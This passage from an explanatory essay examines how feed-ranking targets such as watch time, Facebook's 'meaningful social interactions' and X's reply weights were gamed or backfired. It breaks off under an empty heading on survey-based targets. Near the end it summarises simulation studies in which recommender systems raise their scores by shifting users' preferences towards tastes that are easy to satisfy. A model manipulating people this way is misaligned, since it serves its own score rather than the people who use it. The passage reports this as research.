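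Other corrections do change the target. Zheng and colleagues proposed ranking by "watch-time gain", which compares a viewing with others of videos of similar length and would put the knot video first. But in *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2024) found that corrections of this kind wrongly treat everyone who finishes a video as equally interested, although the rate of explicit feedback, such as likes, varies among finished videos. Someone who finishes a ten-second clip may have had enough, or may have been willing to watch ten minutes of it. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimate how long each person would have watched if the video had been long enough. Nobody can observe that, so the estimate depends on assumptions about why people stop watching.

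*DADF* (2026) is among the latest proposals for dealing with the problem. In live tests on a large short-video platform, *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* (2025) found that a method correcting for differences between users as well as between videos did best on viewing time, skip rate and the number of days on which people used the app. Because the last of these measures retention, the result is some evidence that the bias had been reducing visits to the platform. Even a perfect correction for length would still leave the problem that Kleinberg and colleagues described, in which people stay for a long time because the videos are hard to resist rather than because they are worth the time.

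### Changes that look bad before they look good

In 2015 YouTube noticed sensational tabloid-style videos on people's home pages and began to demote them. After three weeks, viewing time had fallen by 0.5%. After three months it had recovered and risen above the level in a holdout group, according to Doerr's book, as cited by Cunningham and colleagues. In a 2021 article, Goodrow put the eventual gain at 0.5% over two and a half months.

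Demoting the tabloid videos reduced viewing time by 0.5%. Staff working towards the goal of a billion hours were making gains of 0.2% at a time, so the loss cancelled out the gains from two or three successful projects. The change could easily have been rejected if the launch test had measured only viewing time.

Facebook's experiment with fewer quality terms was much the same as YouTube's test in reverse, since it removed protection against low-quality posts instead of adding it. Activity rose at first and later fell. The early gain in impressions was close in size to YouTube's early loss of viewing time. Cunningham and colleagues take the one-month result from an internal document and the two-year result from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz, and they give no figure for the later decline. They report only those two points, so the gain could have become a loss at any time in between.

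A plausible explanation is that people learn slowly. They click on a tempting headline today, and only after many disappointments do they open the app less often. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". But both experiments recorded what people did but not why, so slow learning remains a guess.

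In YouTube's case, viewing time counted against the change over three weeks but supported it over three months, and the longer period was the better guide. Some of the harm that people attribute to engagement targets may therefore come from measuring over too short a period, which a company could fix without changing what it measures. It is hard to know in advance how long to measure, because the two cases offer only three months and two years as reference points.

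YouTube had an obvious reason to publicise a demotion that raised viewing time, and less reason to publicise one that lowered it for good, so its example doesn't show that higher quality always benefits a platform in the long run. However, participants in the 2024 workshop also generally thought that many kinds of quality measure increase long-term retention.

### What happens without engagement ranking

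These failures might suggest that people would be better off if platforms showed the newest posts first instead of ranking by engagement. Academics and Meta researchers tested such chronological feeds on consenting Facebook and Instagram users for three months around the 2020 American presidential election. The table combines the changes in time spent that Cunningham and colleagues report with figures calculated from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023).

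| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | about 20% lower | about 10% lower |
| Share of feed from untrustworthy sources | from 2.6% to 4.4% | from 1.3% to 1.6% |
| Share of feed that was political | from 13.5% to 15.6% | from 5.3% to 5.6% |
| Share of feed that was uncivil | from 3.2% to 1.8% | no decrease |

The chronological feed had no significant effect on political polarisation or political knowledge.

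Other experiments also found that people used the platforms less with chronological feeds. When Facebook tried a partly chronological feed in 2018, time spent was down by 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended. On Twitter, a group of users who had kept a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users, and the rate of "marginally abusive" posts among the posts they saw was about 8% higher.

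The fall in time spent is weak evidence that users were worse off, since time is close to what engagement ranking tries to increase. Retention is stronger evidence, and several platforms told the 2024 workshop that users on chronological feeds also came back substantially less often, a difference that lasted for months or years. Habit may explain part of the difference, but it is still strong evidence against the idea that engagement ranking as a whole drives people away. The Facebook and YouTube reversals concern particular kinds of post within feeds that people, on balance, kept returning to.

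A 2019 internal Facebook analysis found that posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to count as low quality by the company's scoring system. This can be true even though untrustworthy content rose under the chronological feed, because the normal feed in the 2020 experiment was heavily corrected with quality terms. These may have held back untrustworthy sources that the chronological feed let through. The experiment had no group with a feed ranked purely by engagement, so it can't separate the effect of engagement ranking from that of the quality terms.

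The participants were also unusually heavy users. Those who kept the normal feed spent 73% more time on the platform than the average monthly user in the United States, and lighter users might react differently. The experiment also couldn't show how publishers would behave if everyone had a chronological feed. Recency is a proxy too, and publishers could exploit it by posting more often.

### Active seconds on X

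X has put more effort into predicting attention. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* describes two new models that Musk, who owns X, announced in October 2026. One better predicts how long a person will view a post. The other is used earlier, when the system gathers candidate posts, to find ones that people read from beginning to end.

One model could favour long posts, which can accumulate more seconds, and the other short posts, which are easier to finish, so each might offset some of the other's bias. That depends on how much influence each model has. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* noted that X has not disclosed this or said whether all users have the new models. Both outlets also pointed out that a provocative claim can hold a reader's attention as well as a useful explanation can.

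Musk also posted a chart of "user active seconds", which he said were growing exponentially. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures, and Tom's Guide noted that the available data do not establish exponential growth or isolate the effect of the new models. X made similar claims in January 2026, when its head of product said that new users were spending 43% more time in the app. Social Media Today's *X Adds New Features, Claims Record User Engagement* reported that X published no data to support this.

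Musk used to speak of a different quantity, "unregretted user-seconds". Championat's *Соцсеть X начнёт наказывать за негатив, чтобы удержать пользователей* ("X will start penalising negativity to keep users") reports that Musk at one point planned to increase the time people spent on X by showing them fewer negative posts and more informative and entertaining ones. Active seconds include an hour that someone spends quarrelling and later regrets. To exclude that hour, X would have to ask people afterwards how they felt about their time, or find some behaviour that reliably indicates regret.

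## What happened when feeds rewarded comments, replies and reactions?

Writing a comment takes more effort than clicking or watching, so a comment looks like better evidence that a post mattered to someone. Cunningham and colleagues report that participants in the 2024 workshop on ranking generally found high-effort engagement, such as a long comment, more valuable for retention than low-effort engagement, such as a like. In January 2018 Facebook reorganised its News Feed around "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, saying that this would be good for people's wellbeing. It also kept some users on the old ranking and surveyed them, so the change also serves as a test of whether a target chosen to improve wellbeing does so.

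Most of the public evidence comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave to Congress and regulators in 2021.

### Why Facebook changed its target

In December 2017, Facebook promised in *Hard Questions* (2017), a post on whether social media is bad for people, to encourage more "meaningful interactions" and less "passive consumption of low-quality content", even if engagement fell in the short term. A month later, Mosseri (2018) announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the feed would prioritize posts that spark conversations. Mark Zuckerberg cited research that watching media passively was worse for wellbeing than interacting with other people. He expected time spent on Facebook to fall.

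Facebook had another, less publicised reason. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that people had been writing fewer personal posts for years. Staff never fully worked out why, but they suspected that professionally made video was crowding out friends' posts, and they feared that people might eventually leave. An employee in an internal training video gave both reasons, citing an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies and saying that people "will probably leave the app if it's bad for them".

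The two reasons are compatible, but they imply different measures of success. More comments would directly meet a goal of stopping the decline in comments, but they would be only a proxy for improved wellbeing.

The new measure gave points to each interaction.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

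Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the two people were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before that adjustment, a post with ten likes and three significant comments earned as many points as a post with a hundred likes. The company came up with the plan in December 2017 and launched it early the next year, according to KEYT, a California television station.

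This measure could rise without improving wellbeing in at least two ways. First, the stated case for it was about contact with friends and family, but the points also rewarded arguments with strangers, though at a different rate. Second, people who chat a lot with friends on Facebook may be happier simply because they have close friends. If so, getting other people to comment more, even on friends' posts, would not make them happier. Manheim and Garrabrant call this problem causal Goodhart.

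### More interaction, same wellbeing

The change worked by the company's own measures. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed. Tests in August 2018 mostly showed more people using Facebook each day. Users also found posts shared by close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, according to a memo that Hagey and Horwitz quote.

Facebook's 2018 survey of 100,000 people found no measurable difference in wellbeing between users of the new ranking and the six-month holdout group. The large sample makes this more informative than most null results. If half of the respondents were in the holdout, the survey would usually have detected a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations, and if only 5% were, about 0.04. Either would be less than a tenth of a point on a typical ten-point scale.

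Satisfaction with Facebook also barely changed. The share of people choosing the highest level rose by 0.5%, so if 20,000 in every 100,000 had chosen it before, 20,100 did afterwards. The announced purpose of the change was to show people more of their friends and family, but the internal results that Cunningham and colleagues cite were barely significant at best, even on whether the feed showed people who were important to the user.

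But when Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many felt that the quality of their feeds had declined. This doesn't necessarily contradict the rise in satisfaction, because a holdout comparison misses indirect effects. If publishers began writing angrier posts because of the new ranking, people in the holdout would have seen some of those posts too. Opinions of the feed could also have worsened for reasons unrelated to ranking.

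### Publishers and political parties

Facebook had warned publishers to expect less traffic. In the first half of 2018, compared with the previous six months, traffic fell by 13% at BuzzFeed, 12% at ABC News, 46% at Breitbart and 53% at Topix, a site known for local forums. These falls are weak evidence about Goodhart's law, since Facebook intended to show less professional content. The posts that still did well are more relevant.

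In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, emailed a senior Facebook official about a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". The post had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with each other about race. Peretti wrote that Facebook's ranking "isn't actually rewarding content that drives meaningful social interactions" and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content or underperform. BuzzFeed had an interest in regaining traffic, but Facebook's data scientists also took up his complaint in a memo, and company researchers wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

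Political parties told Facebook much the same. After a research trip to the European Union, Facebook staff reported in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team estimated that 80% of its posts were negative, up from half, and blamed the ranking change for the increase. Polish parties described a "social civil war" online, according to Stars and Stripes (2021). Spanish parties said they tried not to attack opponents harshly but used what worked. The staff heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

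These estimates come from people who had reason to blame Facebook for their own conduct, and none has a comparison group. By one outside measure, insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics rose by 43% over 15 months. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because the period began before the ranking changed, with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017.

One study looked at posts by local Democratic and Republican parties in the United States from 2016 to 2021. By the autumn of 2018, engagement with the Republican pages had risen markedly on Facebook but not on Twitter, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* (2022). The difference makes a general shift in Republican enthusiasm a less likely explanation. Kevin Reuning, one of the researchers, said that nobody could identify the cause without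 seeing the algorithm. Engagement figures also don't show whether the posts became nastier.

Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone replied to the criticism, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." He pointed out that partisan divisions in America had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is a fair answer to people who blame Facebook for polarisation as a whole, but it doesn't address the narrower claim by Facebook's own researchers that publishers and parties had changed what they posted because of the ranking. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to conceding this. He said that any optimisation "gets exploited or taken advantage of", and that Facebook had a team to track down such cases and limit them.

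### The anger reaction, from five points to zero

In 2016 Facebook added five reactions to the like button: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. From 2017 each counted as much as five likes. Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that Facebook took a reaction to indicate a stronger impression than a like because it required an extra step. The weight applied equally to all the new reactions, as Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* pointed out in objecting to the headline's suggestion that Facebook had singled out anger. But treating them all alike was itself the problem. Zuckerberg once publicly encouraged people to use the angry reaction to signal dislike, even though doing so would get them more posts of the same kind.

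Facebook cut the weight three times. Three invented posts illustrate the possible effect of each cut. Suppose the model predicts that every thousand viewers will give a post about immigration 20 likes and 50 angry reactions, a wedding photo 20 likes and 50 love reactions, and a recipe 150 likes.

| Date | Weight of angry | Weight of love | Immigration post | Wedding photo | Recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
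| 2017 | 5 | 5 | 270 | 270 | 150 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 | 220 | 220 | 150 |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 95 | 95 | 150 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 | 20 | 120 | 150 |

Until September 2020 the angry post and the wedding photo always tied, because Facebook lowered every reaction together.

In 2019, after the cut to four, Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on political misinformation, low-quality news and posts against vaccines, and that political figures were "weaponizing" them. Staff proposed different weights for different reactions that year, but the company dropped the idea at the last minute. One employee later wrote that "the voice of caution won out". Further research found that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts. In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of all reactions to 1.5, and it later set the weight of anger to zero.

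After that last cut, users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not change. Merrill and Oremus give no sizes for these effects and report no measured results for the cuts to 4 and 1.5. Some of the improvement may come from other changes Facebook made as part of the same adjustment. It raised the weights of the love and sad reactions to 2 and stopped counting single-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes each and which people had used to game the system.

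It isn't surprising that activity held up, since angry reactions were relatively rare. According to a 2020 document, users left 429 million of them a week, compared with 11 billion loves and 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have supplied less than 2% of the points from those three reactions. They made a large difference only to the few posts that attracted many of them, so Facebook could stop counting them with little effect on the rest of the feed. However, posts that started arguments still earned points for the comments.

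Facebook also marked down posts it judged harmful, often by halving their scores. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. A post with a score that high would still be at the top of anyone's feed after the score was halved. Because such errors were rare but enormous, a cap on scores would have helped more than a harsher penalty. Facebook did later cap the weight it used to promote live video, lowering the maximum from 600 to 60 after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

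Facebook staff also tried to fix the measure itself. *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, includes papers showing that staff planned to stop counting bullying, excessive comments and comments on posts that beg for engagement, and debated whether a sticker posted as a comment should earn fewer points.

### Taking comments and shares out of political ranking

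One part of the formula, "downstream MSI", ranked a post higher if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. Early tests showed that weakening this part for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending the change to other kinds of post. According to her notes of the meeting, Zuckerberg was open to testing it, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had adopted MSI two years earlier as a means to wellbeing, but a material drop in MSI was now a reason to reject a change that reduced false and divisive content, regardless of its effect on wellbeing.

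Limiting the fix to certain topics also required software that could recognise those topics. An undated internal Facebook plan proposed dropping the prediction of downstream shares for all posts in countries at risk of violence, because the software missed many political posts there.

Facebook went much further with politics after the Capitol attack. In February 2021 it announced a temporary reduction in political content, and Zuckerberg said people did not want "politics and fighting to take over their experience", according to Axios' *Facebook tries to end its love-hate affair with politics* (2021). That August it said it was expanding tests that put "less emphasis" on predictions of whether someone would comment on or share political posts. In fact it removed those predictions from the ranking of political posts, as a later internal document quoted by Cunningham and colleagues shows. Backstrom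 told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. Two other platforms at the 2024 workshop said they also ranked political and health posts differently.

After Facebook later cut political content more broadly, complaints about misinformation rose, donations through its charity fundraisers fell in the first half of 2022, and users disliked the result, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale Is Impossible To Do Well*. News in general also became less visible. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) compared reactions to news pages with reactions to pages that the changes should not have touched, such as those of Walmart and the NFL, to separate the algorithm's effect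 from a general decline in activity.

### Replies on X

X also gives replies a large weight. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined whether the resulting feed matches what users say they care about. They recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their "For You" feed and the posts from accounts they followed.

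The study used a standard psychological scheme of 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and societal security. Participants reported their own values in a survey, and a language model trained on human judgements labelled the values that each post expressed. Among posts from followed accounts, the researchers estimated which values made a post more likely to reach the "For You" feed. They compared the results with each participant's own ranking of the values using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for reversed rankings.

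Posts from followed accounts matched users' own values moderately well (0.30), so users had evidently chosen whom to follow with some care. But the posts that the feed amplified did not match those values (−0.15 overall).

| Compared with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the feed amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
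| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

A replication found much the same for Democrats (−0.20) and a slight positive match for Republicans (0.04).

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the mismatch. People like and repost what they agree with, but they often reply to object. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but in the code X released in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. If every other interaction had the weight of a like, replies at that rate would supply about two thirds of the total weight. The feed would then show people more posts they object to, which would lead to more objections.

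That explanation is plausible but unproven. The study is observational, as Epstein told 404 Media (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026), and the paper itself calls for a causal test. The evidence about individual behaviour is also limited to 961 interactions by 149 people over 24 hours. Only about 65 of these (6.8%) were replies, split between two parties. X might amplify conservative values for some other reason, which would produce a mismatch for Democrats even without any replies.

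A person's values are also not the same as what they want to read. Someone who cares little for tradition may still want to know what traditionalists are proposing, particularly in the weeks before a presidential election. Asking people which posts they want is a more direct test. An audit of Twitter, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, did this and found that users were less likely to prefer the political posts the algorithm had picked.

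Facebook's angry reactions and X's replies are flawed targets for the same reason: the system counts an interaction as approval whatever its motive. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) quotes Michael Bernstein, the study's senior author, as saying that people engage with some posts because they agree and with others because they are angry, and that platforms treat it all as a desire for more. Predicting more accurately who will reply doesn't help, because even a correctly predicted reply can be furious. A platform has to learn something about the motive or give the interaction less weight.

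X has tried to infer why people reply to a post from their relationship with its author. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said in August 2026 that the platform no longer favours replies as it once did. He acknowledged that people who replied angrily to posts had been shown more like them. He said a "15x boost" for predicted replies to friends' posts had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, but gave no data for this. Facebook's 2018 formula also scored friends and strangers differently, and Peretti complained about its results that same year.

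## How do creators and users adapt to the target?

BuzzFeed's staff and Poland's political parties said they had changed what they posted because Facebook rewarded comments. Holdout comparisons tend to miss these changes, so researchers have tried to work out in theory what creators will do. Users adapt too, and some like or report posts mainly to influence what the feed shows later. In simulations, a recommender can improve its score by changing what its users want.

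### Creators who mix quality with tricks

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who compete for a place in a feed ranked by engagement. Each creator makes one item and decides how much quality to put into it and how many tricks, such as a sensational headline. Both raise engagement, but tricks are cheaper. Quality makes the item more valuable to the viewer, and tricks make it less valuable. The platform shows each viewer the most engaging item among those that are worth viewing at all, and the creator of that item earns 1. In the simplest version,

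engagement = quality + tricks

value to the viewer = b + quality − tricks/t

cost to the creator = quality + g × tricks

Here b is the value of an item made with no effort, t is the viewer's tolerance of tricks, and g (less than 1) is the effort that tricks take relative to quality.

Tricks take less effort than quality to raise engagement, so a creator keeps adding them until the item is barely worth viewing. After that, the creator can add more tricks only by also adding quality. Competition pushes both up until the effort costs as much as a creator could hope to earn. The table shows the results for two creators and identical viewers, with b = 0.5 and t = 1.

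| What the platform ranks by | Cost of tricks relative to quality | Average quality seen | Average tricks seen | Average value to the viewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Free | 0.67 | 1.17 | 0 |
| Engagement | Half | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| Nothing (random choice) | Either | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Quality alone | Either | 0.67 | 0 | 1.17 |

Average quality falls by more than half when tricks take more effort. Creators then have less effort left for quality, and an item with fewer tricks needs less quality to stay worth viewing. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms may improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, since that makes gaming the ranking easier. But viewers in this example gain nothing from the extra quality, because creators cancel it out with tricks. Viewers are very slightly better off when tricks take more effort.

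Random choice serves these viewers much better than engagement ranking. Under random choice, nobody gains by adding tricks, so creators make no effort of any kind and viewers get the basic value of 0.5. Random choice does better whenever viewers are identical and an item made without effort is worth something. If such an item is worth nothing, viewers get zero under both methods. With two kinds of viewer who differ in their tolerance of tricks, engagement ranking does better in some cases where the tolerances are fairly close, and random choice does better in some where they are far apart.

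The comparison makes random choice look better than it would on a real platform, because each creator in the model makes only one item. If a real platform chose at random, creators could get a bigger share of the feed by posting more items. The model also makes engagement ranking look better than it would in practice, because it assumes that viewers know what an item is worth before they view it, so headlines never fool them. Real viewers often find out only afterwards, so creators can attract them with tricks and less quality than the model requires.

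Even a platform that cares only about engagement might do better to rank by quality. When there are many kinds of viewer, each creator can hope to win only a small group and so puts in little effort. Immorlica and colleagues construct a case like this in which ranking by engagement produces less engagement than ranking by quality. They suggest that occasional feedback from users might be a good enough substitute for observing quality directly, which platforms can't do.

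The model also predicts that items with more tricks will have higher quality. To check this, the researchers used a survey in which 1,730 Twitter users had rated the top posts in their personalised and chronological feeds. They measured a post's tricks by how much anger readers saw in it, and its quality by its number of likes. The rank correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the personalised feeds and 0.09 in the chronological ones. For non-political posts in the chronological feeds, it was practically zero. Likes are a questionable measure of quality because they are a form of engagement, so the result could mean only that angry posts attract likes. It also doesn't test the claims about tricks that take more effort or about random choice.

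### Begging, stretching and copying

The simplest way for creators to raise engagement is to ask for it. In December 2017 Facebook said it would demote "engagement bait", meaning posts that urge people to like, comment, share or tag their friends. A month later it announced the new ranking that made comments more valuable, which gave creators a stronger reason to ask for them. Facebook staff later planned to stop counting comments on such posts, so the demotion had evidently not solved the problem.

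Video makers can also stretch their material. A viewing-time target rewards this directly, and advertising adds a second reason. YouTube allows adverts in the middle of a video only above a minimum length, which was ten minutes until July 2020 and has been eight since then. Someone with seven minutes of material therefore has an incentive to add another minute, though this doesn't show how many creators do so. The drift towards longer videos on Kuaishou is consistent with stretching, but the recommender's own bias could also have caused it.

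Creators can copy successful posts without knowing the formula, as did the page administrators in Kosovo and Macedonia whom Facebook identified in 2019. Facebook's lists of its 20 most-viewed posts and links, published in 2021 and 2022, provide a partial measure of this kind of behaviour. Cunningham and colleagues cite an analysis by the Integrity Institute, a group of technology workers, which found that between 60% and 80% of the posts failed a basic quality check. A post failed if the account was anonymous, the material was unoriginal, it relied on a spammy network of pages or groups, or it broke Facebook's rules. This definition is broad, since an anonymous account may post good material, and the top 20 posts are weak evidence about the ordinary feed. But a creator who successfully games the target would end up among the most-viewed posts.

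### Mass-produced video

AI tools have made it almost as cheap to make a new video as to copy one. *Measured from the feed* (2026) puts the output of the services for which figures exist at about 6.2 billion videos a year. Most of that total comes from the providers' own published counts, and about 3.8 billion comes from a single service, Grok Imagine. The researchers measured only about 133 million a year themselves, by collecting videos from the public feed of OpenAI's Sora and monitoring a counter on HeyGen's website. These figures count videos produced, many of which may never have reached a feed.

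There is less evidence about audiences. According to *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), four of the ten YouTube channels with the most subscribers in May 2025 used AI-generated material in every video. Some of these channels showed signs of artificially inflated growth and view counts, so it is unclear how popular they are with real people.

The same paper quotes 404 Media's description of such material as "brute force attacking the algorithms". The attack works because making more videos raises the chance that at least one succeeds. If each video has a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking off, someone who makes one a week would wait 19 years on average for a success, while someone who generates a thousand in a month has a 63% chance of at least one. The failures cost almost nothing. Having more videos compete for the same places also makes selection harsher, and rare but enormous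 errors in a score do the most damage when selection is harsh.

Platforms both pay for this material and try to limit it. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) notes that TikTok's Creator Rewards Program pays mainly for virality and, as of August 2026, had a threshold of 100,000 views in the past 30 days. A creator could reach that with one popular video or with a thousand videos seen a hundred times each. YouTube built Google's Veo 3 video generator into Shorts, its short-video service. It also updated its guidelines on mass-produced and repetitious content in July 2025, and its chief executive, Neal Mohan, named "managing AI slop" as a priority for 2026.

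### Users who steer the feed

Recommenders usually treat a like as a reaction to the item. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people also use likes to influence what comes next. The researchers built a music player and analysed the behaviour of 657 people who used it for two five-minute sessions. The player chose songs at random throughout, and only the instructions differed. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the rest nothing. Separately, half of all participants expected personal recommendations at the end.

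Participants in the likes group rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 in the listening-time group. Average listening time did not differ significantly between the groups. People who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more ratings than those who didn't, and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds. They seem to have hurried through the songs to give the algorithm as much information as possible. But a system that used listening time to infer their tastes might have treated the skips as signs that they disliked the music.

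Participants who were told that likes matter may have pressed "like" just to please the researchers. Cen and colleagues reply that the listening-time group gave fewer ratings than the group that received no information, though neither group was told anything about ratings. This isn't quite convincing, because telling people that listening time matters more implies that likes matter less. The effect of telling participants to expect recommendations is better evidence against this explanation, since those instructions didn't single out any behaviour.

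In a follow-up survey, about 47% of participants described doing something similar on real platforms. This figure is unreliable because ChatGPT sorted the answers in ten runs, and the share varied between runs with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a like to get more punk, explaining that "sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm". Others withheld likes from songs they enjoyed to avoid getting too many similar ones, kept several accounts, or browsed privately so that passing interests wouldn't be recorded.

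Most of these people were trying to help the recommender, and a like that means "more of this, please" may even be a better guide than one that means "I enjoyed this". Problems arise when the platform can't tell the two apart. Cen and colleagues point out that a new algorithm could get more likes in a test because users are less happy with its choices and are working harder to correct it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, a theoretical paper from 2025, models users who choose what to engage with and an algorithm that learns only whether they engaged, so a tactical refusal looks the same as dislike.

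Some users want to change what other people see. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 study that found that some Twitter users reported posts and accounts, or dismissed posts, to benefit themselves or a cause. Platforms have responded by capping how much these signals count and by scoring how much they trust each user's reports. Platforms have less reason to resist campaigns that promote a post. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) shows that, under certain conditions, a platform that measures its success by engagement gains when users band together to promote an item, because they add likes and comments without withdrawing any.

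### Recommenders that change their users

A recommender that predicts clicks can improve its accuracy by learning more about its users or by making them easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) simulated a news service in which both were possible. Showing users an article increased their interest in similar ones, and users who disliked what they saw used the service less. None of the recommenders planned ahead. But in one version, 20 of them ran in parallel, and every ten steps the training procedure replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate.

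This selection made the recommenders accurate sooner and made users' interests change faster and further. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, the selected ones had changed their users more than equally accurate ones trained without selection. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically narrowed to a single type of user. Krueger and colleagues built these influences into the simulation, so it can't show that they exist in real life. But it shows that choosing the best performers can favour recommenders that change their users, even if nobody designed them to. A company that repeatedly keeps whichever version wins its tests may be making the same kind of selection more slowly.

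Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied recommenders that plan ahead. Their simulated users gradually adopted tastes that the feed was likely to satisfy, and users with certain tastes were more predictable and so easier to engage. One recommender maximised immediate engagement, and another maximised engagement over the whole period. A third also planned ahead, but was penalised if its choices would have scored badly by users' initial tastes or by the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

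| Recommender | Engagement, by current tastes | Score by original tastes | Score by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term with penalties | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by moving users towards tastes that were easy to serve. Its recommendations had slightly negative value by the standard of users' original tastes. The penalties prevented most of this but reduced engagement by about 30%.

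Users' original tastes are not a perfect standard either. Somebody who comes to love jazz through a recommender may be glad of the change. Carroll and colleagues accept that preferences can shift for good reasons, and say they chose a setting in which manipulation would improve the long-term recommender's results. They also wrote that nobody had yet measured how much of this manipulation happens in practice. YouTube and Meta have worked on training recommenders for long-term results, so the incentive may well exist outside simulations, but the simulated experiments don't show that any real recommender has manipulated its users.

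### Which of these routes would raise a survey score?

If the platform asked viewers whether a video had been worth their time, padding it wouldn't help much and might well backfire. A misleading headline would also be much less effective if viewers answered after watching. Creators could still beg viewers for a good rating, as businesses do with customers, but they wouldn't know which viewers the platform would survey.

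Copying and mass production would survive the change more easily. Creators can't see survey answers, but they can see how many people each video reaches. If the feed ranked by predicted survey answers, creators could use reach to infer which videos had high predicted scores, and someone with a thousand quickly made videos could find the few whose scores were too high. A stolen joke, however, may be just as funny as the original. Its survey score would then be accurate, and the harm would be to the person who wrote the joke.

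Users could use survey answers to steer their recommendations, as they do with likes. A person who enjoyed a song but wants no more like it may give it a low rating, which is misleading if the question was about enjoyment. Facebook has also asked people whether they want to see more or fewer posts like a given one, and answering "fewer" for the same reason would give the platform the information it needs. Organised groups would find surveys harder to exploit than the report button, because the platform decides whom to ask and when.

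None of this protects a survey from a recommender that changes what users want. Krueger and colleagues note that this problem can arise whenever training relies on human feedback, since one way to get better feedback is to make people easier to please. It can happen without anyone lying or gaming the system. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, engagement is the value users get, judged by their tastes at the time, so an honest satisfaction survey would have ranked the long-term recommender highest. To detect the change, a platform would have to know what those users wanted before, or compare them with similar people who had used a different feed.

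## How is a survey answer turned into a ranking target?

A platform that wants to rank by survey answers has very few of them, which is a more basic problem than the ways creators and users may distort them. Most viewers are never asked about a given video, and many of those who are asked don't answer. A feed needs a score for every candidate video and every viewer, so the platform trains a model to predict what each viewer would have answered. The feed then maximises those predictions. Goodhart's law can operate in two gaps, one between the prediction and the answer and another between the answer and what the viewer values.

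### From one question to a score for every video

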